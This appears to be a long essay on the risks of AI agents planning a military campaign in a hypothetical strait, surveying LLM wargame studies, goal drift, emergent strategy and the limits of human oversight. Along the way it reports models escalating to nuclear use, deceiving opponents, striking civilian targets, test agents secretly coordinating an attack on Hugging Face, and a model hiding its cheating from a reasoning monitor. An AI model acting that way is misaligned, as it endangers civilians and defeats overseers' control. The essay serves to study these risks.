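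The count of 20 games may be too high. Payne ranked the actions on a numerical scale and counted everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards as tactical use. But the scale puts two kinds of threat against cities above battlefield strikes, so he could have counted a game in which a model only made a threat.

All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Gemini chose one deliberately, and GPT-5.2 launched two by accident because of a rule that sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Payne had added the rule to imitate technical failures and miscommunication. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), his short account of the study, he writes that the models showed little horror at nuclear war, even though he had reminded them of its effects.

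The models also deceived each other. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At higher levels of escalation, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Misleading an enemy is normal in war, so this isn't evidence that Claude would mislead its own commander. The false reports in *Instrumental Choices* are more relevant to that question because those agents were reporting to the people they worked for.

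### What a deadline changed

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when it was running out of time. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it held back for most of the first 18 turns, then chose several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19, when it was one turn from defeat. It described the strikes as controlled and limited to military targets, but the accident rule turned them into an all-out nuclear attack.

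The strait campaign has deadlines too, on days 10 and 40. A commander who had tested an agent only in exercises without deadlines might have seen it act only cautiously, and might not know what it would do on day 39, just before the second deadline.

This result seems to conflict with *Instrumental Choices*, in which calling a job critical had no effect. The difference may be that an agent can still have a safe way to finish a critical job. For a losing player, a deadline makes restraint lead to certain defeat, much like blocking the approved route. If so, pressure matters mainly when it leaves the agent with no acceptable way to succeed. But Payne's deadline games also had more frightening scenarios, including a threatened coup and an expected nuclear attack, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

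### Does the aggression come from the models or from the game?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made concessions lost territory and got nothing in return. The rules placed no value on peace itself, and neither would an agent in the strait that counts only merchant ships. The written scenarios also encouraged escalation. In several, the player read that backing down would be disastrous, and in one, that failing to strike first "means certain destruction". Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack in that scenario.

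The play must have depended on the model as well as the rules, because different models played very differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained through entire open-ended games while it slowly lost, and Claude threatened cities but never launched an all-out attack.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) think that much of this behavior comes from the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They express their doubts in private, so a model trained on the public record would not learn about them.

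They also argue against treating games between language models as wargames, which exist to study human judgment. Games between models provide information about the models but very little about how people would handle a crisis. This is a sound objection to using Payne's results to predict human wars, and he largely agrees. It does not apply here, because the question is how models behave.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) makes a more direct challenge. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They ran their own game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute, in which the AI players could write their own moves and set their own aims. In the first version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the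 two sides still found a way out of the crisis. In the third, the researchers explicitly told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear war.

The researchers suggest that the objectives in the game cause the escalation, and that the results of earlier studies may reflect the games' rules more than the models. They admit that a few runs of each version can't settle this. Unlike Payne's game, theirs gave players no fixed goals and no menu of actions, and they don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying each factor separately.

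If models are peaceful until someone gives them an objective to achieve against an opponent, as this explanation suggests, then giving an agent a military campaign to run creates the dangerous condition. Unlike the players in the first two versions, the strait agent would never choose its own goals. However, its objective could be much milder than settling a dispute on one side's terms, and a commander can write restraint into it.

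League and Dawson also describe a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the AI player for France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of how the war had gone. They suspect the models were repeating history instead of reasoning about the game. An agent in the strait could make a similar error if the crisis looked like a famous one but differed in an important way.

Payne acknowledges that twenty-one games are enough to reveal large patterns but too few for firm statistics, that the scenarios cover a small part of what could happen in a real crisis, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested. He also stresses that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

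### Attacks on civilian targets

The strait commander has forbidden attacks on civilian ships and ports. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether models respect that kind of limit. He ran 90 simulated crises, set in three parts of the world, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 directed military action over several turns. He then checked their choices of target against the laws of war, which forbid deliberate attacks on civilian objects.

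All three models broke this rule, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall concludes that when an armed force picks a model, it also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept.

The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on. On Drinkall's scale of simulated civilian casualties, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This would be worrying in a 40-day campaign, because a commander who checked the agent's choices closely in week one might be seeing its most careful ones. However, some of the rise may reflect the worsening crises, and the simulations were far shorter than a campaign.

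Drinkall tested ordinary commercial models, and he doesn't claim that his results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. A military developer could train a model in the laws of war and add software that rejects any target on a protected list. The results mainly show that a commander shouldn't assume a general-purpose model already has these limits.

### From the tests to a real headquarters

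None of these studies gives a rate that a commander could apply to the strait. The finding most likely to apply there is that agents take more forbidden steps when the permitted ones stop working. It comes from matched comparisons, is consistent with how GPT-5.2 behaved under deadlines, and doesn't require the agent to have hidden ambitions. The frequency of nuclear use in Payne's games is much less likely to apply, because it depends on a scoring system that no real commander would choose.

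Role-play makes the war games especially hard to interpret. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. Payne described one of the two leaders his models played as unpredictable, cunning and fond of dramatic gestures, so a model in that role might escalate because the character would. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each. But a headquarters would also give its agent a role, and the agent's orders would move real ships. The objection therefore matters more for what the tests reveal about a model's character than for what the model might do in command.

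A fixed menu of actions could distort the results in either direction. Payne's models had to choose an action every turn and couldn't ask a superior for advice or wait for better intelligence, as the strait agent could. But they could propose a ceasefire, and none ever did. An agent that can write its own orders also has many more ways to cause harm than a list of 30 actions allows.

The findings may also not hold for newer models. Payne's version of Claude dates from May 2025, and Drinkall's GPT-4o is older. Newer models may have better judgment and safety training, but they may also be better at finding shortcuts, and the OLMo-3 results show that the rate of such behaviour can rise or fall as training continues. An armed force would have to test the exact version it planned to use, with the same tools and instructions.

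The tests may also mislead because models can sometimes recognise them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their records and found 11 clear cases of this in 1,680 runs. The agent did not use the shortcut in ten of these cases. In the other, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test and used the shortcut anyway. The researchers could find only suspicions that a model had written down, so the real number may be higher. If recognising a test makes agents behave better, the office studies understate the risk.

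In a war game, recognizing the test could have the opposite effect. A model that thinks a nuclear crisis is a game has no reason to value the lives in it, and may escalate to win. Payne's results would then overstate the danger in a real war, provided the model could tell a real war from a game. But armed forces train with the same software and the same kinds of message that they use in combat, so an agent that had spent months in exercises might mistake the first day of a real campaign for another exercise.

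## How can a campaign come to follow a strategy that no commander chose?

A campaign can depart from its commander's plan even if no agent breaks a rule or seeks power. This can happen through an emergent strategy, a pattern of action that forms during an operation without anyone choosing it as the plan. Such a strategy can come from a search that finds an unexpected way to satisfy the objective, from a long series of small changes, or from many agents reacting to one another.

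### EURISKO's fleets

In July 1981, players of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame, met in California for their national championship. Each player designed a war fleet on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. The winning fleet came from EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, who had never played the game (Johnson, 1984, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*).

Lenat gave EURISKO 146 concepts from the game, such as agility and damage, and the program kept a number for how much each was worth. It designed fleets, fought simulated battles between them and adjusted the numbers, repeating this about 10,000 times. The program lowered the value of energy guns from 500 to 100 once it found how easily armour stopped them. EURISKO was optimising only for a fleet that would win a battle under the tournament's rules.

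Most human players built about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small guns. In its first battle it lost 50 ships and destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20. Most of its other opponents gave up within minutes. The players had designed ships that were worth preserving, as a real navy would, but the rules didn't penalize losing crews, and fleets didn't have to carry their losses into later battles. They also didn't have to cross long distances, so being slow was only a small disadvantage.

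The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and published the final version only about a week beforehand. EURISKO won again, partly with ships that sank themselves when damaged so they wouldn't slow the rest of the fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers threatened to end the tournament if he won a third time, so he stayed away.

Lenat read EURISKO's results each morning and removed mistakes, and he gave himself 60% of the credit. He also found that one rule EURISKO had written for itself exploited his scoring system. The rule's value kept rising, but all it did was look up the most valuable new concepts and enter its own name as their creator.

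### AlphaStar's league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a video game in which players build up an economy and an army at the same time. AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then played in a league against many versions of itself. Some of these were "exploiters", which trained only to beat the main versions and so exposed their weaknesses. The main versions trained to maximise their chance of beating the other versions in the league, and the final ones ranked above 99.8% of human players.

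An earlier version had surprised professional players in matches that DeepMind showed in January 2019. For example, it trained more workers than experts thought useful, which left it with spares when the opponent raided its base. Human players had learned their habits from one another, whereas the league rewarded any strategy that won. Some of this version's success came from seeing more of the map at once than a person could and controlling its units more precisely. DeepMind restricted both abilities in the later system.

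After ten straight wins, AlphaStar lost a live game to Grzegorz Komincz, a Polish professional. He kept raiding its base from the air, and its army kept turning back to deal with him instead of attacking. Experts had predicted neither the program's strengths nor this weakness.

### Surprise as the aim

Lenat and DeepMind wanted to win, and the surprise was a by-product. DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes a programme that makes surprise a goal, with agents searching simulated wars for "novel and surprising courses of action". The software runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time, with up to 10,000 simulated participants. At those speeds, the 40-day campaign in the strait would take between 35 seconds and six minutes. People can't review that many plans, so the software scores them against numerical measures and sends only the few with the highest scores to more detailed simulators and human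 reviewers.

In Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023), SCEPTER's manager, Aaron Kofford, called the programme a tool for humans and said his team was still finding out whether the idea could work. One contractor combined rules from experts with machine learning, and another had experts draw flowcharts of what could happen next. The third, BAE Systems, trained simplified copies of military simulators, fast enough to run over and over. BAE's Marco Pravia acknowledged that somebody has to judge which details are minor enough to leave out. BAE later won $12 million for a second phase, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning*. DARPA's description gives no example of a strategy that surprised planners, so SCEPTER is so far evidence only of what the military wants from such a search.

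A wider search also increases the effect of the simulator's mistakes. Suppose the simulator scores a plan at its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, the best-scoring of 10 plans will look better than it is by about 1.1 standard deviations (the typical spread in quality between plans), and the best of 10,000 by about 2.7. The larger search is still worth doing because it finds a better plan on average. But half of that plan's apparent advantage comes from errors, and planners will find the plan surprising partly because it relies on something that isn't true.

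Suppose the simulator for the strait assumes that the enemy never fires near the larger power's warships. A search could then find that merchant ships are safest right beside those warships. The resulting plan gets 40 ships through each day and respects every limit in the orders, but it also uses the sailors of a nuclear-armed state as a shield without their government's agreement. If the enemy fires anyway, the coalition may cause the wider war that its commander wanted to avoid.

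SCEPTER at least keeps the search for a plan separate from the war, because people see a proposed plan before anyone acts on it. *From Rules to Reasoning* (Straford, Reliford and Milligan, 2026) tests agents in a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of three drones, and describes a planned next version that would go further by exploring, evaluating and combining strategies by itself from one round to the next.

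### Five reasonable changes in the strait

A campaign can end up just as far from its commander's wishes without any clever search. Suppose the strait agent is allowed to replan without approval and makes five changes after traffic starts on day 10.

| Day | Problem | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Merchant ships arrive at odd times and the escorts wait for them | Ships must book a place in a convoy |
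| 17 | The ally closes its air base to combat flights | Convoys become fewer and larger, and the fastest ships get places first |
| 21 | Enemy boats harass ships further out | Patrols move towards the harbours the boats come from |
| 26 | The patrols still arrive too late | Patrols stay outside those harbours and turn boats back |
| 31 | The larger power's escorted ships hold up the convoys | Those ships may use the channel only at night |

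Each change solves that day's problem and improves on the plan before it. On day 31, 40 ships are getting through and every limit still holds. The coalition has put no troops ashore, attacked no civilian ship or port, and used no extra forces. But it now decides who may use an international strait, blockades part of the enemy's coast, and tells a nuclear power's navy when to sail. The commander had asked for normal traffic without a wider war, and would surely have refused this plan if the agent had proposed it on day one, but nobody ever had to decide on the plan as a whole.

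A series of changes moves a plan further if they all go in the same direction. Suppose an agent replans daily for 40 days, and each change moves the plan by one unit. If the directions are random, the plan will typically end about six units from where it began (the square root of 40). If they are all the same, it will end 40 units away. In the strait, the changes go in the same direction because the enemy keeps applying the same pressure and the agent keeps trying to protect the same metric. An agent that compares each plan only with the previous one will not notice how far the plan has moved overall.

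### Goal drift in tests

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report* by having language models manage a fund's investments. The instructions set a goal, such as low carbon emissions, and then news articles and emails from stakeholders pushed the agent towards a competing one, such as profit. All four models drifted to some degree. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stuck to its goal almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). All four drifted less when they were told firmly that the original goal was their only one.

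In other runs, the agents first pursued a temporary goal as a step towards the real one. The longer they pursued the temporary goal, the further they drifted from the real one afterwards. Campaigns involve many temporary goals, such as holding a position until the minesweepers have passed.

Those models are now obsolete. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models from 2025 and found practically no drift over 30 rounds of pressure, except in the older GPT-4o-mini. But when they let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 rounds and then had a newer model take over, several of the newer models adopted the drift. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in all the fund experiments.

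After a temporary goal ended, many models also corrected only part of their behavior. They identified the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept old holdings that they should have sold. The strait agent could make the same mistake with the patrols it sent outward on day 21 to deal with harassment. If the harassment stopped on day 28, the next plan might assign new ships correctly but leave the old patrols where they were.

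The takeover result matters for armed forces if they replace models as quickly as Hegseth wants. A new model could take charge of the strait in week four and inherit three weeks of its predecessor's records. Even if it is the better planner, it may treat the half-finished blockade as the plan. However, Menon and colleagues ran each fund experiment only ten times, and when they also tested for inherited drift in a simulated emergency room, they found that it depended heavily on the setting.

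Agents are more likely to exceed their limits when the pressure to do so appeals to a worthwhile value. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that programming agents increasingly broke the limits in their instructions when the pressure invoked a safety-related value such as privacy or security. The number of steps taken had a less consistent effect. Appeals to safety arise constantly in war, because almost any step beyond the commander's limits can be defended as protecting the crews.

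Agents also drift off course while keeping the right goal. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that after an agent strayed from the standard sequence of steps for a job, its next step was about 21 percentage points more likely to stray too in runs that eventually succeeded, and 25 points more likely in runs that failed. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of planning with large collections of software tools, classed 72% of GPT-5.4's failures as drift from which the agent never recovered, usually after a promising start. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to correct in time because each action looks plausible in context, and a check at the end may reveal the problem only after the agent has done most of the work.

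A plan that moves away from what people would have written isn't always worse. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared agents' plans for using websites with human plans. After the agents explored a site and replanned, the share of steps that perfectly matched the human plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed more of their subgoals. They had learned something about the site that was missing from the first plan. A commander who forbade all departures from the original plan would lose this benefit.

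### Losing sight of the whole board

A press report on one game of Civilization, in which players develop rival empires over hundreds of turns, described a language-model agent that fixated on a single rival's cultural lead and spent about fifty turns on nuclear weapons. One game can't show how common such fixations are. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) recorded 23 full games of Civilization VI and measured how often agents check on the game beyond their current task.

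The game has six ways to win, so a player must watch for rivals who are about to win in a way the player has ignored. A person sees much of this on the screen, but the agents saw only the information they requested. Their instructions advised them to check every player's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 games they lost, a check would have revealed the danger at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of those games, the agent never checked during that time.

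The agents also wrote down what they intended to do next and often didn't do it. In a sample of 142 commitments, they carried out about 58% within ten turns, counting partly finished ones as half. They may have sensibly changed their minds about some of the rest, but the measure can't distinguish that from neglect. Andrews and colleagues describe the study as a pilot, and it had no human or simple scripted player for comparison. Still, if an agent in command behaved like this, its written plan for the coming week would be a poor guide to what the force would do.

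### When many agents act together

An emergent strategy can also arise between agents, even if none of them drifts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had not told them to (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

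METR published its investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. Their assigned work already involved breaking into computers, so attacking a real company was a smaller step for them than it would be for an agent managing supplies. But the result was still closer to a joint operation than to the 1,200 separate attempts the test's designers had planned for.

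The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why such a group's behavior is hard to predict from its members. In his example, the first of 100 people in a square will riot alone, the second will join one other rioter, the third will join two, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical. METR's findings don't establish that the agents influenced one another in this way. If the agents did, testing them one at a time would reveal little about what a thousand would do together.

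In the strait, one agent might run supply, another the escorts and a third intelligence. The supply agent sees escorts burning more fuel near the enemy's coast and moves its tankers closer. The escort agent finds fuel there and plans longer patrols. The intelligence agent gives priority to the area where most of the ships now are, and finds more threats there because it is looking harder. Each agent can give a good reason for its own part, but the campaign has shifted towards the enemy's coast without any agent recording a decision to move it there.

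*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, predicts that agents will work with one another under minimal supervision and increasingly define courses of action themselves. The political scientist Michael Mazarr considers a more extreme future in which agents advise or direct whole governments. For *AI as Strategist* (2026), he had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in a series of strategic scenarios.

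Mazarr expects strategy to become a continuous exchange in which agents make dozens of moves a day, probing and experimenting to find an advantage. Two dozen moves a day would come to almost a thousand over 40 days, and the strategy would be the way those moves fitted together. Even agents that understand the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral towards conflict. Leaders might be afraid to intervene because the exchange was moving too fast for them to take over safely, and could become observers of their own country's strategy. Mazarr calls his evidence anecdotal, since he ran only a few scenarios with a few models. He doubts that leaders would ever hand over strategic decisions completely, but he thinks they could drift into it by leaving the hard thinking to the software.

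### Human strategies that nobody planned

Human organisations were following strategies that nobody chose long before there were AI agents. The management scholars Henry Mintzberg and James Waters argued in *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985) that an organisation seldom ends up following the strategy it intended. Part of the intended strategy is never carried out, and separate decisions form patterns that nobody planned. They did not regard this as a failure, because an organisation that only carries out its plans can't learn as it goes.

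Some armies have won battles through moves their commander didn't order. At Missionary Ridge in Tennessee, in November 1863, Ulysses Grant ordered Union troops to take the trenches at the foot of the ridge. The troops took the trenches but came under fire from above, and many continued up the slope without orders. Grant angrily asked who had sent them. They broke the Confederate line and won the battle. Mission command relies on soldiers and officers to see chances that headquarters has missed, and an agent that never surprised its commander would be of little use in that role.

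Other emergent strategies have been disastrous, such as American policy in Vietnam, which Mintzberg had studied earlier. The United States had fewer than a thousand military advisers there in 1960 and more than half a million troops by the end of 1968. The increase came from many separate decisions, and officials could usually present the latest one as a limited response to the latest setback. The table of changes in the strait shows much the same pattern, so people as well as machines can drift into a strategy.

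The escalation in Vietnam took eight years, whereas the strait agent makes its five changes in 19 days. Elections, hearings in Congress and officials who argued from the inside against the escalation did not prevent it, but they gave people many chances to see where it was heading. A large staff also contains people with different views, careers and consciences, any of whom may object. A group of agents running on one model may share the same blind spot, though the 500 or so agents that stayed out of the Hugging Face attack show that copies don't always act alike.

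Commanders want to surprise the enemy, so they would have welcomed a fleet like EURISKO's on their own side. A strange plan from SCEPTER can surprise the commander too without doing harm, because SCEPTER only proposes it. The surprise becomes dangerous when the commander learns of the strategy after the force has begun to follow it, just as OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face after it had begun.

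Grant was watching from a nearby hill and could see within minutes what his troops were doing. In Mintzberg's account, leaders can adopt an emergent pattern as their plan or stop it, but they have to recognise it first. On day 31, the strait commander could still do either. The agent would report a booking system, larger convoys, patrols and a timetable. It might never use the word "blockade", because it never decided to start one.

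## Can human staff check a plan they did not make?

One way to stop an unwanted blockade is to have officers read each of the agent's decisions, and the reason given for it, before the force acts. This step-by-step audit works well for a short plan. A campaign involves too much to read, and the worst fault may not lie in any single step.

### The arithmetic of an audit

Suppose the plan for the strait has ten decision points with three options at each. That makes 3^10, or 59,049, possible routes through the campaign. An officer can check the agent's route by looking at ten decisions, but confirming that it is the best would mean comparing it with the other 59,048. At one minute per route, working day and night, that would take 41 days, a day longer than the campaign.

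Human planners don't make this comparison either. They discard most routes without examining them, because they know from experience that sending ships through uncleared mines is hopeless. When an agent makes the plan, the agent decides which routes to discard. Talbert (2026) warns in *The Triage Trap* of workflows in which AI determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives.

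The agent makes more decisions once the campaign is under way. If it makes 2,000 a day, from fuel deliveries to patrol routes, and an officer needs two minutes to read each one, reading a single day's decisions would take about 67 hours of staff time.

| What the staff checks each day | Number of checks | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| A random 5% of decisions | 100 | 3.3 |
| Every decision | 2,000 | 67 |
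| Every pair of decisions | 1,999,000 | About 67,000 |

If an AI agent makes 2,000 decisions a day and an officer spends two minutes reading each one, the reading takes about 67 hours, or the full time of seven officers working ten-hour days. But two minutes is only long enough to see whether a decision makes sense by itself. If an officer needs 20 minutes to trace what else depends on it, the work takes 667 hours a day, and a staff of 50 has only 500.

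Checking a random 5% sample takes little staff time, but it catches a single bad decision only one time in twenty. If the agent makes the same mistake in 45 decisions, the sample will include at least one of them about 90% of the time. Sampling can reveal that an agent habitually misreads fuel reports, but it would probably miss the one order that starts a war. The staff could read every order to use weapons and sample the rest. That is a sensible rule, but they would then only have sampled the decisions that led to the blockade, which were convoy bookings and patrol routes.

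Staff who check a sample of orders one by one will find no error if each order is sound and only the combination is wrong. Suppose that on day 22 one order sends a tanker into port for repairs, another lends the only other tanker to the patrols, and a third brings a convoy forward by a day. An officer who reads the orders separately will approve all three, and the convoy will have no fuel. Software can catch this conflict with a simple rule that one tanker can't be in two places, but it's much harder to write a rule that recognises when several orders add up to a blockade.

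### What the page leaves out

An officer can catch a false statement in a plan by checking it against its source, but to notice an omission, the officer needs an independent idea of what the plan should contain. Planners usually get that idea by doing the analysis themselves. This seriously weakens any review of work by language models, since most of the models' failures to meet requirements in MA-Bench were omissions.

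Unstated assumptions are just as hard to see. Suppose the plan for days 20 to 30 depends on insurers continuing to cover voyages through the strait, but doesn't mention insurance. Every figure in the plan may still be correct. An officer who had spent a week on the mission analysis might remember that the cover expires on day 24, but one who received the finished plan that morning would have no particular reason to think about it.

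People who are short of time look for signs of quality instead of checking the work itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on how people supervise automated systems in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In one study, experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Chatbot users in other studies took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts are often reasonable. Most of the research comes from civilian work, so it can't establish how often a military staff would take them.

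A fluent rationale can also hide the fact that nobody has made a choice. Denzel, the planner at US Forces Japan, warns that plans with evenly weighted objectives and balanced lines of effort look complete, so a staff may present them before the commander has decided which objective should give way. He has seen staffs treat a model's coherent recommendation as a substitute for a decision. He argues that before language models, drafting took so much work that planners had to dwell on the difficult parts.

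In its new plan on day 17, for example, the agent might say it will sustain merchant traffic, protect the force and limit escalation. Nobody on the staff would object to those aims, but without the air base the coalition can't achieve all three as well as before, so the plan has to prioritize some over others. If the new schedule gives each convoy two escorts instead of four, the agent has put traffic ahead of safety. The commander would have to find that decision in the schedule, because the agent's rationale doesn't mention a trade-off.

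### Do military staff defer to machines?

In recent experiments, military participants deferred to software less than critics of military AI expected. Those critics often predict that officers will approve whatever the software proposes. Researchers call excessive trust in a machine "automation bias" and reluctance to take its good advice "algorithm aversion".

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task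 in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

The cadets followed the AI system's wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These are percentages of all the easier trials, including those in which the advice was correct. In a statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets were more willing to change their answer when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested.

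Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. But they counted any failure to switch as a rejection. Their totals are close to the number of all the easier trials with AI advice, so the 45% probably includes many people who had the right answer from the start. Distrust of good advice can still be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

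*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found distrust in a task closer to real targeting, using a replica of a decision-support system that recommends targets. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments were averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with two colleagues. He reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detail.

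Higher approval doesn't by itself show better judgment, because a language model can produce persuasive detail for a bad plan as easily as for a good one. Still, more detail may help people recognise sound advice, and the abstract reports more thoughtful evaluations.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment with 81 officer cadets in Australia. The cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The sample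 was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

These results should make critics less confident that officers will approve everything, but we can learn little from them about supervising a campaign. The participants made one quick decision at a time, and in the American and Australian studies they could check the advice with their own eyes. The West Point cadets also had to give their own answer before they saw any advice. A staff officer who receives a finished plan has not had to come up with one first, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision first.

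None of these experiments lasted for weeks, either. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. A system's good record makes this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people followed more bad advice from consistently very accurate systems than from systems whose accuracy varied. By week three, the officers in the strait may have approved thousands of sound decisions in a row. The experiments also tested only whether people would accept a wrong answer, not whether they would notice that an answer was missing.

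### Davidovic's argument about human judgment

Davidovic argues that human approval may involve very little human judgment when an agent has done the work leading up to it, a problem that alert officers would not solve. Her test is whether an ordinary explanation of why something happened would include a person's judgment. If it would not, she thinks the person's presence is "window-dressing".

She traces the problem to the four features that make these agents useful. An agent with initiative decides when it has enough information and when to consult a person. Programmers can write a rule about when it must ask, but a language model may still have to interpret that rule. The agent also interprets conflicting reports in ways people can't fully trace. When it turns a commander's intent into subgoals, it puts that intent into its own terms. Its memory changes how it interprets new information,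 so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an officer. The officer then can't tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

An agent's memory makes an audit harder, because the reviewer would need to know what the agent had stored as well as what it did. Suppose the agent warns an approaching ship on day 23 and orders a patrol to turn back a similar ship on day 24. An officer comparing the two decisions might see an inconsistency if they didn't know that the agent was relying on a report from day 6.

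Davidovic considers the objection that people have already exercised judgment by designing and testing the agent. She accepts that a person need not make every decision. But she thinks the agent's subgoals and memory put so much distance between human intentions and the result that neither the developer's intent nor the commander's can explain the result. She also argues that officers supervising the agent in real time would have so much work that they would have to use another AI system to do it. They would then be judging whether the agents were performing as expected rather than whether the operation was right.

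Another objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who receives only part of the evidence. The police report that a murder suspect was seen nearby and owns the right type of gun, but leave out a video that proves he was elsewhere. The prosecutor files the charge, but the mistake happens mainly because the police chose to leave out the video.

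This comparison works well for a single strike, where the evidence about a target may almost settle the decision. A campaign also involves choices that evidence can't settle, such as how much risk of a wider war to accept. The strait commander's limits explain why no troops went ashore, so human judgment shaped that outcome. But none of the commander's decisions explain why patrols were turning boats back on day 26. Davidovic's test is therefore more useful for identifying which outcomes human judgment explains than for condemning every use of an agent.

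Commanders have always depended on information that other people selected. Davidovic can reply that on a human staff, a person selects the information and can answer for it. She thinks the problem probably has no remedy for now in the lethal operations she writes about. Her case is weaker for an agent that drafts a supply plan, because an officer can still go back to the original figures.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

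Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and officers could read this text for signs of trouble. A second model could search all of it and pass suspicious passages to a person. On day 21, the strait agent might write that enemy boats couldn't reach the shipping lanes if patrols waited outside their harbours. An officer who saw that note would have five days to prevent the blockade.

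In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught much more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers trained that model to avoid reasoning the monitor would flag, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

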